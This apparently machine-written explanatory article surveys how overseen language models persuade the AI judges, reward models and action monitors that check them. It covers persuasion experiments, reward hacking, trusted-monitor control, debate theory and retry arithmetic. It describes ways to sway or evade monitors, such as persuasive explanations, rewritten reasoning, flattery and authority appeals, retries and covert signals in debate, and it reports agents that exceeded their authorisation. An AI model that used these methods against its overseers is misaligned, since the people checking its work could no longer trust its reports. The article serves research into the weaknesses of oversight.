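# Persuasion of AI monitors and judges by the models they oversee

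## Models that judge other models, and what counts as persuading them

Developers now use language models to check the work of other language models. A checking model may grade another model's answers, supply the scores used to train it, or decide whether an agent (a model that acts through software tools) can run its next command. The model under review writes much of the text that the checking model reads. Researchers who study the persuasion of AI judges and monitors ask how often this text leads the checking model to approve work that does not deserve it.

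In one example from *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed a judge an image, a question about the image and a wrong answer, which the judge labelled "definitely incorrect". When they added an explanation supporting the same answer and changed nothing else, the judge labelled the answer "definitely correct". Across 14 judges, 36 to 39% of the wrong answers first labelled "definitely incorrect" were accepted when they came with a plausible explanation of 80 to 100 words. With generic filler that was structured like an explanation but had no content about the question, the judges accepted 10%, so the changed format of the input accounts for only part of the effect.

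In this research, the policy model is the model under review, which may still be in training. A judge is a language model that scores an answer, accepts or rejects it, or picks the better of two. A monitor watches an agent's actions and can flag or block them. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. An explanation is any text that supports an answer or action, whether the model wrote it before or after.

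### Three jobs for a judging model

Researchers use judges to measure how often a system is right when they can't check its answers mechanically. The judge sees the task and the answer, and often an explanation too. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), for example, judges saw a mathematics problem and a candidate solution, and scored the solution for correctness. Persuasive wording doesn't affect whether a solution is correct, but all 14 judges were susceptible to it and frequently gave inflated scores to wrong solutions.

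Judges of agents have more to read. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a team from the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign gave judges the screenshot, chain of thought and action from every step of a web agent's attempt at a task. One task was to find a hotel package starting on March 30. The agent clicked March 31, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the error and marked the attempt as a failure. When the team rewrote the chain of thought to report the correct date, leaving the click and screenshots unchanged, the judge marked the attempt as a success.

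If a judge accepts bad work during an evaluation, the benchmark overstates what the system can do, and people who choose or release a system based on that benchmark rely on an inflated score. If the judge rejects good work, the benchmark understates what the system can do. An error that affected every system equally would not change their ranking, but a judge that responds to fluent explanations will favour whichever system writes them best.

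A judge whose score is used as the reward in training is called a reward model. It may see exactly what an evaluation judge sees, but its mistakes also affect the model being trained, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If a reward model slightly overrates a certain kind of wrong answer, the model will produce more answers of that kind over many rounds. Wrongly rejecting good answers makes good behaviour rarer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI is improving its reward models and trying to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in rewards, graders, tools or oversight.

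If a reward model's score depends on the chain of thought, training puts pressure on the reasoning text as well as the result, and the model being trained may learn to write reasoning that scores well. Developers sometimes expose the chain of thought to the reward by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's report that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

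The third job is to approve an agent's actions before they run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company worried that people had stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Claude Code's "auto mode" hands the decision to a model. New sessions on several paid plans began using it by default on August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

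Monitors differ widely in what they read. The Claude Code monitor is reasoning-blind. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines a chain-of-thought monitor as one that reads the agent's reasoning along with other relevant information and flags what looks suspicious or harmful. The operator can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or review it in more depth. OpenAI's monitors track reasoning and tool use, and the company also runs classifiers on the model's internal activations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

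A monitor's wrong approval can cause irreversible damage. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A wrong refusal usually does less harm, though how much less depends on the system around the monitor. In Claude Code, the agent receives the refusal and tries another route, and the session stops for a human only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. eWeek reports that OpenAI staff have 30 minutes to confirm that an alarm was false before the company halts the process. Monitoring also adds 20% to the inference compute it covers, according to an OpenAI estimate reported by Help Net Security.

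### What counts as persuasion

An overseen model persuades its judge or monitor when its text raises approval without a matching rise in the quality of the work being judged. This definition is narrower than the usual one. *LLM Wardens* (2026), a study of oversight in conversations, borrows El-Sayed and colleagues' phrase "a way of exerting influence to shape a belief or action", which would cover both a sound proof and a bluff. The same study treats deception as a special case, in which the model tries to instil a false belief. Persuasion of a judge need not involve false statements, because a model can make a bad answer look better than it is while saying only true things about it.

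Three other things can raise a judge's approval. To see how they differ, suppose the question is how many months have exactly 30 days. The right answer is four.

A policy model is asked how many months have exactly 30 days. It answers "four" and lists April, June, September and November. A judge model that was uncertain of the answer can check the list against its knowledge of the calendar, which gives it better reason to accept. The explanation makes approval more likely, as it should, because the list is correct.

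Now the model answers "five" and lists April, June, August, September and November. The list is just as neat, but August has 31 days. If the judge accepts the answer because of the list, it has been persuaded by the text. It would also have been persuaded if the model had given no list and the judge had accepted the answer because the model said it had gone through the calendar twice.

A prompt injection is text that works as a command to the model reading it. For example, the model being graded answers "five" and adds a line ordering the grader to record full marks. That line gives no reason to believe the answer is five, and the same line could follow any answer to any question.

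Finally, the model might answer "five" and add a row of stray punctuation that happens to raise this particular judge's score but would look like noise to a human reader. Related real attacks can use ordinary words. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which phrases unrelated to the content inflated scores regardless of the answer's quality.

These differences affect how a developer can defend a judge. A developer can search for commands addressed to the grader, or for strings that no ordinary writer would produce. Persuasive text is much harder to detect this way because it resembles helpful text on the surface. The true list of months and the false one differ by a single word, and a judge can tell them apart only by checking the months against a calendar.

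Persuasion and prompt injection are different kinds of text, but a judge may process them in the same way. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) traces how persuasive text overrides a model's factual knowledge in multiple-choice questions. A small set of attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) responds to persuasive keywords and changes which option the model copies into its answer. The paper found the same mechanism in indirect prompt injections, which reach a model through a document it retrieves. It is still an open question whether the same components are involved when a model writes freely, as many judges do.

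A judge that changes its mind may be right to do so. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) covers models that judge legal disputes and read arguments from the parties. Some smaller models were hard to persuade, apparently because they had difficulty weighing the arguments. Larger models that resisted seemed instead to have formed their own view of the question. The researchers did not assess the quality of the final decisions, so their results cannot separate the changes of mind that were improvements from those that were errors. Making that distinction requires tasks with known right answers.

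The definition does not depend on what the policy model intends. In one condition of their experiment, Cai and colleagues told a model to rewrite its reasoning using 41 named persuasion techniques. Training can also lead a model to persuade, without any such instruction or any plan to mislead. Suppose a model produces eight answers to a question and the reward model scores the confident ones a little higher, including those that are wrong. Training then makes confident answers more likely, and after enough rounds the model writes confidently whether or not it is right.

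The third route is habit. Language models routinely write fluent support for an answer, and that may be enough to persuade a judge. In the same experiment, the deliberately persuasive texts lowered the share of wrong answers that judges rejected by an average of 12.5 percentage points. Ordinary justifications, written without persuasion techniques, lowered it by 12.7 points. These justifications were still one-sided, because the researchers had asked the writing model to explain why a given answer was the answer, but chains of thought that the model produced while working out its own answer lowered the share by 13.8 points. Anthropic makes a similar point about agents. An agent that has no hostile aim but is too eager to finish a user's task may still rationalise a step that the user never authorised, and a monitor that reads the rationalisation may let the step through.

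### Why a weaker model often checks a stronger one

Intent does matter when developers decide which model should do the checking. A trusted model is one that its operators assume will not work against them. An untrusted model may also be well behaved, but its operators do not assume so because they cannot rule out that it might work against them.

Developers have lacked a dependable way to show that a highly capable model has no hidden aims. It is easier to show that a model is too weak to plan and carry out a deception. Developers therefore tend to trust less capable models and leave the most capable ones, which do the most useful work, untrusted. A second strong model could serve as the monitor, but the same doubt would apply to it. A small model is also cheap enough to read every action, so people, who are slow and expensive, can review only what it flags.

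AI control is a line of research on getting useful work safely out of models that may be trying to subvert their safeguards. According to *Back to Basics* (2026), nearly all of its methods still rely on a weaker trusted monitor. The monitor reads some view of the agent's behaviour and gives a suspicion score, and a high score triggers an audit, a handover or a fresh attempt at the step. The system's safety therefore depends on how good the monitor is.

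A weak monitor can do this well. In a test described in *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI used GPT-4o to watch an agent that was then the company's most advanced model. The monitor was very effective at catching reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal. It did much better when it read the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and outputs. But more text does not always help, even with a newer monitor. In a British government test reported in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of violations by GPT-6 Astra when it read the actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought.

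A weaker checker may be unable to verify a stronger model's claims, which gives it more reason to rely on the explanation. The results from Cai and colleagues are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. Explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 20 points among the eight open models, none larger than 32 billion parameters. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models and rose for the other two. The two groups differ in many ways besides capability, and the researchers ran the commercial models at the lowest available reasoning setting.

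### Measuring the effect

A judge's false acceptance rate is the share of bad work (wrong answers, failed tasks, forbidden actions) that it approves, and its false rejection rate is the share of good work that it rejects. To measure persuasion, experimenters keep the work the same, add the text being tested, and record how each rate changes.

Terms vary between sources, and "false positive" is easy to misread. In *Gaming the Judge*, a false positive is a failed task that the judge calls a success. For Anthropic, it is a harmless action that the monitor blocks. A low false positive rate is therefore a claim about safety in *Gaming the Judge* but about convenience in Anthropic's usage.

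| Source | Term for false acceptance | Term for false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 100% minus the correct rejection rate | Incorrect rejection rate |
| *Gaming the Judge* | False positive rate | 100% minus recall |
| Anthropic | False negative rate | False positive rate |

The Claude Code monitor has a false rejection rate of 0.4%, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. Its false acceptance rate on dangerous actions from real sessions is 17%, but that figure is based on only 52 actions, of which the monitor missed about nine.

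Some researchers also report a flip rate, the share of a judge's correct rejections that turn into acceptances once the text is present. Cai and colleagues point out that this measure can mislead. A judge that rejects 80 wrong answers and then accepts 40 of them has the same 50% flip rate as one that rejects four and then accepts two, but it lets through twenty times as many additional errors.

Both error rates are necessary because either one alone can fail to distinguish a helpful explanation from a merely persuasive one. If explanations helped judges recognize what was right, false rejections would fall, and false acceptances would fall or hold steady. In this experiment, attaching ordinary justifications lowered the average false rejection rate from 23.3% to 12.6% but raised the false acceptance rate from 57.6% to 70.3%. Overall accuracy dropped by less than two points, because the additional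 right answers that judges accepted nearly offset the additional wrong ones. On average, the judges became more lenient (a shift in their decision criterion), with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (their discriminability).

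## Theory: what a judge can learn from a speaker who wants approval

Long before language models, economists studied a general version of the problem that Cai and colleagues found in their judges: how much a listener can learn from a speaker who gains whenever the listener agrees. The answer depends on whether the speaker can say anything, can hide evidence but not forge it, or can choose in advance which evidence to collect. AI researchers later added the case of a speaker who has to face an opponent.

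In the economists' models, the listener starts with a prior, an initial estimate of how likely a claim is to be true, and revises it by Bayes' rule. Under this rule, a message raises the estimate only if the speaker is more likely to send it when the claim is true than when it is false.

### Cheap talk

Suppose a policy model answers 100 questions and gets 30 right. The judge knows that 30 answers are right but not which ones. It accepts an answer only if it is at least 50% likely to be right, so without more information it rejects all 100.

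Suppose the policy model, which can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, can now add a sentence to any answer it chooses. If the judge accepted every answer that came with "I checked this twice", the policy model would benefit from attaching the sentence to all 100. Only 30% of the answers with the sentence would then be right, the same share as before. A judge that accounts for the policy model's incentives therefore ignores the sentence and keeps rejecting every answer. Other wording would not help, because the policy model would attach whichever message earned the most approvals to both right and wrong answers.

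Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. If the speaker wants approval whatever the truth, a rational listener learns nothing from such a message.

A speaker and a listener whose interests partly overlap can do better. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a speaker in effect divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the proof, and the theorem stands.

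For example, suppose the quality of an answer can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The judge wants its score to match the quality, while the policy model wants a score 0.12 higher. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for the honesty of language models that give advice, includes the exact solution for this case. The policy model can credibly report only whether the quality is below or above 0.26, and the judge responds with the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.13 or 0.63. The threshold is 0.26 because the policy model wants an answer of that quality to score 0.38, halfway between the two available scores, so it has no reason to prefer either report. It prefers the lower score for answers below the threshold and the higher score for answers above it.

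With a bias of 0.01, the policy model can credibly distinguish seven intervals, and with a bias of 0.08, only three. With two intervals, the dividing line sits at 0.5 minus twice the bias, so it reaches zero at a bias of 0.25. The judge learns nothing at that bias or above.

A policy model whose only reward is the judge's score gains from a higher score on every answer, so it resembles the speaker with 100 answers more than the speaker with a small bias. Developers can restore some common interest between the model and the judge by checking some of the answers against known solutions and rewarding the model accordingly.

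### Verifiable disclosure

Cheap talk is uninformative because the speaker can say the same thing whether or not it is true. In separate papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered speakers who have to tell the truth but not necessarily the whole truth, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) summarise the assumption in *Bayesian Persuasion*.

Suppose a coding agent has run ten tests on its program, and every number of passes from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The agent can show the judge the results or withhold them, but it can't fake them. If the judge assumed that a silent agent had an average program, it would credit that agent with five passes, so agents with six or more would show their results. The remaining silent agents would have between zero and five passes, with an average of 2.5, so those with three, four or five would also show their results. That leaves zero, one and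 two, with an average of one, so the agent with two passes discloses. The average is then half a pass, so the agent with one pass discloses too. Only an agent with no passes stays silent, so the judge can work out every agent's score.

Economists call this process unravelling. It happens only if disclosure is free and the judge knows the agent has results to show. Suppose instead that 11 of 22 agents never ran the tests, and that their programs would pass five on average. The other 11 each have a different score from 0 to 10. The agents without results have to stay silent, so agents with four or fewer passes can stay silent too without revealing that they scored badly. The silent group contains 16 agents with an average of 65/16, or about 4.1 passes. An agent with four passes does slightly better by staying silent, and an agent with none is judged as if it had about four.

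A developer can prevent this by requiring every agent to run the tests and recording that it did. More generally, disclosure theory supports giving judges evidence that the policy model cannot write, such as the output of a test program or a screenshot. The judge still has to use that evidence, and the judge in *Gaming the Judge* approved the failed hotel search even though it had the screenshots.

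### Bayesian persuasion

A speaker who must report everything it finds may still be able to choose where to look. Kamenica and Gentzkow studied this choice using the example of a prosecutor and a courtroom judge. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to summon and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

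If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he orders a perfect investigation, she convicts 30% of defendants. His best choice is an investigation that indicates guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the investigation indicates guilt for 60 people, 30 guilty and 30 innocent. When the judge sees this result, she puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50%, which meets her threshold, so she convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants in total, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

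Bayes' rule allows this because it requires only that the judge's revised estimates average to the prior. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor reveals that 40 defendants are certainly innocent, which loses him no convictions because the judge would have acquitted them anyway. This lets him raise her estimate of guilt for the other 60 just to the threshold.

The same numbers apply to the policy model, which got 30 of 100 answers right. To match the prosecutor's result, it would write its explanations as follows.

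| Explanation | Right answers | Wrong answers | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 30 | 30 | Accept |
| Admits doubt | 0 | 40 | Reject |

The judge makes 30 errors, all false acceptances. Without explanations, it would have rejected everything and also made 30 errors, all false rejections. The explanations carry information, but they leave the judge's accuracy at 70% while raising the policy model's approvals from 0 to 60.

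A stricter approval threshold lowers the highest approval rate the policy model can reach, which is the prior divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, that rate is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. With a threshold of 0.9, it is 0.3/0.9, or about 33%, so the judge approves roughly three wrong answers along with the 30 right ones. This assumes that the policy model adapts to the new threshold. If it kept attaching confident explanations to 30 wrong answers, a confident answer would still be only 50% likely to be right, and the judge would reject all 100 answers.

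Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication can give the speaker a larger gain, so a rational judge with these numbers will approve at most 60% of the answers. A judge that approved 80 of the 100 answers would be wrong about at least 50 of those 80, and no rational judge with a threshold of 0.5 would knowingly do that.

#### Can a language model commit?

The prosecutor's success depends on committing to an investigation before he knows what it will find, and on being unable to alter the result afterwards. If he could simply announce that the defendant was guilty, he would always do so, and his announcement would be cheap talk. Kamenica and Gentzkow give clinical trials as a real example of commitment, because researchers have to register the design before they enrol anyone. They also show that letting the speaker conceal results doesn't change the outcome, as long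 as the listener knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the speaker reports. A coding agent that chooses its own tests could therefore persuade a judge using only genuine results.

Researchers disagree about whether the theory of commitment fits language models. *Truthful AI Advisors* treats a model's advice as cheap talk, because the model writes after it has seen the relevant input and can't bind itself to a policy that someone else has verified. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that training on human approval selects text for its effect on what readers believe, which makes the model's words a designed signal like the prosecutor's.

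Training does settle how a model tends to write before any particular question arrives, and a model with frozen weights can't revise those tendencies when it detects that an answer is wrong. But the listener also has to know the speaker's rule, and training the policy model doesn't teach the judge that rule. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) covers listeners who have to work out the rule over repeated rounds. They need to learn how often each message goes with each state of the world, so a judge would have to find out afterwards which answers were right. A judge with frozen weights can't learn from those results unless someone puts them in its prompt, and a policy model's tendencies change with every training update. Commitment therefore describes a deployed model with a known record better than it describes a model still in training.

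Partial commitment can be enough for the speaker. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, an official report sometimes reaches the listener as promised and is otherwise a message of the speaker's choice, and the listener can't tell which. Suppose the prosecutor can secretly replace a fraction of the investigation's reports with a finding of guilt. If he replaces half of them, 35 of the 70 innocent defendants receive a false finding of guilt. They outnumber the 30 guilty defendants, so the courtroom judge stops convicting anyone. If he replaces only a fifth, 14 innocent defendants receive a false finding. He can then order a stricter investigation that wrongly implicates 16 more, which brings him back to 60 convictions. He can get as many convictions as a fully reliable prosecutor as long as he replaces no more than three in seven reports, but he gets none if he replaces more.

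### Debate

In all these models, one speaker controls what the judge hears. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding an opponent of similar ability. Two AI models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and one model's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a model's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth. The researchers say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

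The simplest example in "AI safety via debate" is a debate over where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who decided before Bob's last reply could have chosen wrongly, but each debater has a reason to supply the fact that the other left out. The debaters don't have to list every consideration for and against both places. They follow a single line of argument, and because each side chooses its strongest reply at every step, the outcome is evidence about the lines they didn't explore.

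A counting problem shows how this could let a weak judge check a claim that it couldn't evaluate alone. There are 25 prime numbers up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26. She has to say how many lie between 1 and 50 and how many between 51 and 100. The two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, Alice splits that range in half, and they repeat the process. After at most seven splits, Alice is defending a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge checks that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. The judge has only had to add a few counts and test one number. Alice could only have avoided losing by giving the right total at the start.

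Irving and colleagues express the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Their judge can do only a polynomial amount of work, meaning that its effort grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. When a single model presents an answer with supporting evidence, this judge can settle the problems in a class called NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP as well as problems such as finding perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues describe this as an analogy and don't expect trainable models to solve all of PSPACE.

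Debate helps by reducing a large claim that the judge can't check to a small one that it can. If the debate never reaches a claim the judge can check, the opponent only adds more cheap talk. Irving and colleagues note, for example, that two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### Obfuscated arguments

Bob could win the counting debate because he knew how many primes each range contained. The original theory assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who always know such things. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that a human could check, so the method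 covers fewer problems.

Without a full written argument, a dishonest debater can hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose Alice multiplies two very large primes and claims that the product is prime. Bob can show that she is wrong with a quick test. But if Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor, Bob has to say which range does. He would have to factor the number, which no one knows how to do efficiently. Both debaters know that the argument contains an error, but neither can find it.

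Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge can't simply side with a debater who insists that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, nearly every step the judge inspects turns out to be sound. The problem arose on its own in experiments that Elizabeth Barnes reported in 2020, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025).

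Their reply is a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until a human judges the last one. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, positive if she has the direction right and negative if she has it wrong.

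Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that his figure is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Bob can still maintain that her main claim is false, because he is certain that one of the ten subclaims fails, so Alice no longer gains anything from obfuscation.

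An honest prover must also be able to win against a dishonest estimator. The rewards therefore increase from round to round, and the human's judgement decides the last and largest reward. A prover who has answered correctly throughout can then recover whatever she lost earlier to false estimates.

This guarantee for honest provers requires stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts produce only limited doubt about the conclusion. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. One sixth of all the studies could turn out to be flawed before that majority disappeared. By contrast, a ten-step proof fails if any step fails. If Bob gives each step a 90% chance of being correct, the ten doubts could add up to certainty that the proof contains an error. The protocol can't distinguish a correct argument of this kind from an obfuscated one,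 so it rejects both, making some false rejections in order to avoid false acceptances.

The guarantee also holds only on average over a set of questions, so a dishonest prover might still win on a few of them. The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so that number has to stay small. An earlier version of the paper stated the theorem with an incorrect definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

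*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol for the same class of problems. Bob now either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or picks one of her subclaims at random to examine. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when in truth fewer than half do. At least 17 of her 66 statements must then be false, so a random pick exposes her about one time in four. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single false statement could change the result, and Bob might have to examine all 50 to find it. The rules let him object that her argument is too fragile instead.

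Checking a paper may itself require breaking it into subclaims. With three levels, Bob's chance of following a lie all the way down is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64. He would need about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of catching Alice, still far fewer than the roughly 970,000 claims in the full tree. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. They also prove that a protocol that only asks humans for verdicts cannot do substantially better without assumptions about how people reach them.

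A debate that reaches the right verdict may still influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can usually win with several different true arguments, and can choose among them according to what else they convey. In the protocol the paper analyses, the debater reports probabilities and the verifier tolerates small errors. The debater can shift its reports slightly up or down within that tolerance to pass on information unrelated to the question. Each shift reveals little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper partly addresses this by checking for deviations that persist over several rounds, which requires more work from the verifier.

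### Repeated attempts

Bob's random checks succeed through repetition, and the same arithmetic helps a policy model that can try more than once. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers. A policy model submits a bad answer, and after each rejection it submits another. If the attempts are independent, the judge rejects all five with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59,

so at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, or 41%. With ten attempts the figure is 65%, and with 22 it is 90%.

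Selection alone can cause this, even if the policy model doesn't write more persuasively. If a developer samples eight answers to a question and keeps any that the judge accepts, the judge will accept at least one 57% of the time even when all eight are wrong. Irving and colleagues allowed for this in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits by letting the dishonest player try all nine wrong labels for each image and counting a win for it if any of them succeeded.

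Independence fails if the judge's errors depend on the question. Suppose the judge accepts any wrong answer to one question in ten and never errs on the others. Its false acceptance rate is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of five attempts at the same question succeeds is also only 10%. In a milder case, the judge has a 20% chance of error on each attempt for half the questions and never errs on the rest. At least one of five attempts then succeeds 34% of the time.

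If the policy model learns from rejections, its attempts are not independent, and repeated attempts are more likely to succeed than they would be if they were. If its chance of success rose from 10% to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% over five attempts, at least one would succeed 68% of the time. The error rate on single answers doesn't determine this risk, so an operator needs to measure success over whole sequences of attempts. Limiting the number of attempts lowers the risk. With three independent attempts at 10% each, for example, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%. A limit doesn't help if the judge's verdict depends only on the question, because a second attempt is then no more likely to succeed than the first.

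### Judges that respond to wording

The economic models assume that the judge applies Bayes' rule and understands what the speaker wants, and the proofs about debate assume that the judge answers sufficiently small questions correctly. A language-model judge can violate both assumptions.

A judge might apply Bayes' rule and still hold false beliefs about the speaker. Suppose the judge of the 100 answers believes that "I checked this twice" accompanies 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. It would then give an answer with that sentence a 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79%, chance of being right, and accept it. If the policy model adds the sentence to every answer, the judge accepts all 100 and is wrong on 70 of them. A judge model could learn a belief like this from human writing, in which people who give detailed reasons may often be right. Better information about the policy model would correct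 the belief.

Other errors are harder to explain this way. A rise in approvals doesn't by itself show that a judge is irrational, since the rational judge in the courtroom example went from convicting no one to convicting 60% of defendants. Text without content is a better test, because a judge learns nothing about the answer from reading it. Generic filler changed some of the verdicts of Cai and colleagues' judges. The attention heads identified in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* respond to keywords, which doesn't require estimating whether the claim is true.

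This also weakens the case for debate. If wording can sway the judge on the last small claim, the honest debater may lose an argument that it should win in theory. Irving and colleagues raised a similar concern about people, who tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and suggested taking a majority vote of several judges. A vote helps if the judges make different mistakes, but copies of one language model are likely to be swayed by the same wording.

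## Experiments that attach appeals or explanations to a fixed answer

An ideal judge ignores claims that any speaker could make. To measure how far real judges fall short of this, researchers show a judge the same answer with and without added text. Because the answer doesn't change, any change in the verdict must come from the added text.

A language model can give different verdicts on identical input, so experimenters reduce the randomness in its output or average several runs. Adding an appeal or explanation also changes several things at once, including the input's length, its tone and the reasons it offers. To find out which of these affected the verdict, experimenters have to compare several kinds of added text.

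### Appeals added to wrong solutions

*Can You Trick the Grader?*, by Yerin Hwang and colleagues at Seoul National University and LG AI Research, tests appeals that have nothing to do with the mathematics being graded. The team took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college-level problems. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each question with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation, and the researchers checked that a reader could follow the reasoning. Fourteen judges then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added appeal.

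There were seven kinds of appeal:

- Consistency claims that the judge has approved similar work before.
- Majority claims that most people agree with the solution.
- Authority claims that an expert has checked it.
- Identity tells the judge that approval fits its role as a logical model.
- Reciprocity asks for fair treatment in return for the writer's effort.
- Flattery praises the judge's expertise.
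- Pity admits that the solution may have flaws and pleads difficult circumstances.

A model could attach any of these to any solution, and the judge can't verify them, so they are what economists call cheap talk.

The paper's main results cover four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5. Each judge was tested on six benchmarks, giving 24 combinations in which each appeal could raise the average score.

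| Appeal | Cases in which the score rose (of 24) | Mean rise in those cases | Mean change over all 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Consistency | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Identity | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

The counts and mean rises come from the paper. The mean rises include only cases in which the score rose, so they would be positive even for an appeal that had no effect. The last column averages the changes the paper lists for all 24 cases. By that average, the majority and pity appeals lowered scores. The pity appeal may have lowered them because it includes an admission that the solution has weaknesses.

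If an appeal had no effect and scores moved at random, about 12 of the 24 would rise. The counts for reciprocity and consistency are far above 12, while the count for flattery is only a little above it.

Even the strongest appeal had a small effect, raising the four judges' average score for these wrong solutions by 3.2%, from about 3.5 out of 5 to about 3.6. The 3.5 they gave without any appeal is a much larger problem, though some of those marks may be fair. The judges were instructed to score clarity, completeness and precision as well as correctness, so a clearly written solution with one mistake could earn partial credit.

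The experiment had no pass mark, so it is hard to tell how many wrong solutions the appeals would get past a judge. The effect of a tenth of a point would depend on how many solutions scored just below the mark. All the solutions were wrong, so the results also can't show whether the appeals would have raised the scores of correct solutions by as much.

All 14 judges raised their scores for some appeals, but to very different degrees. GPT-4o did so in only 14 of its 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark, and its scores fell by an average of 0.7% across all 42. When the solution claimed an expert's approval, the smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, raised its scores by 53% on the 40-question benchmark and by 3 to 5% on the other five.

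Larger models were not reliably harder to sway. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the consistency appeal raised scores by roughly 4% in the 1-billion-parameter model, 9% at 3 billion, 8% at 7 billion, 2% at 14 billion and 4% at 72 billion. Llama 3.1 was swayed more often at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. The researchers suggest that stronger models may understand an appeal better and so respond to it more, but they didn't test this.

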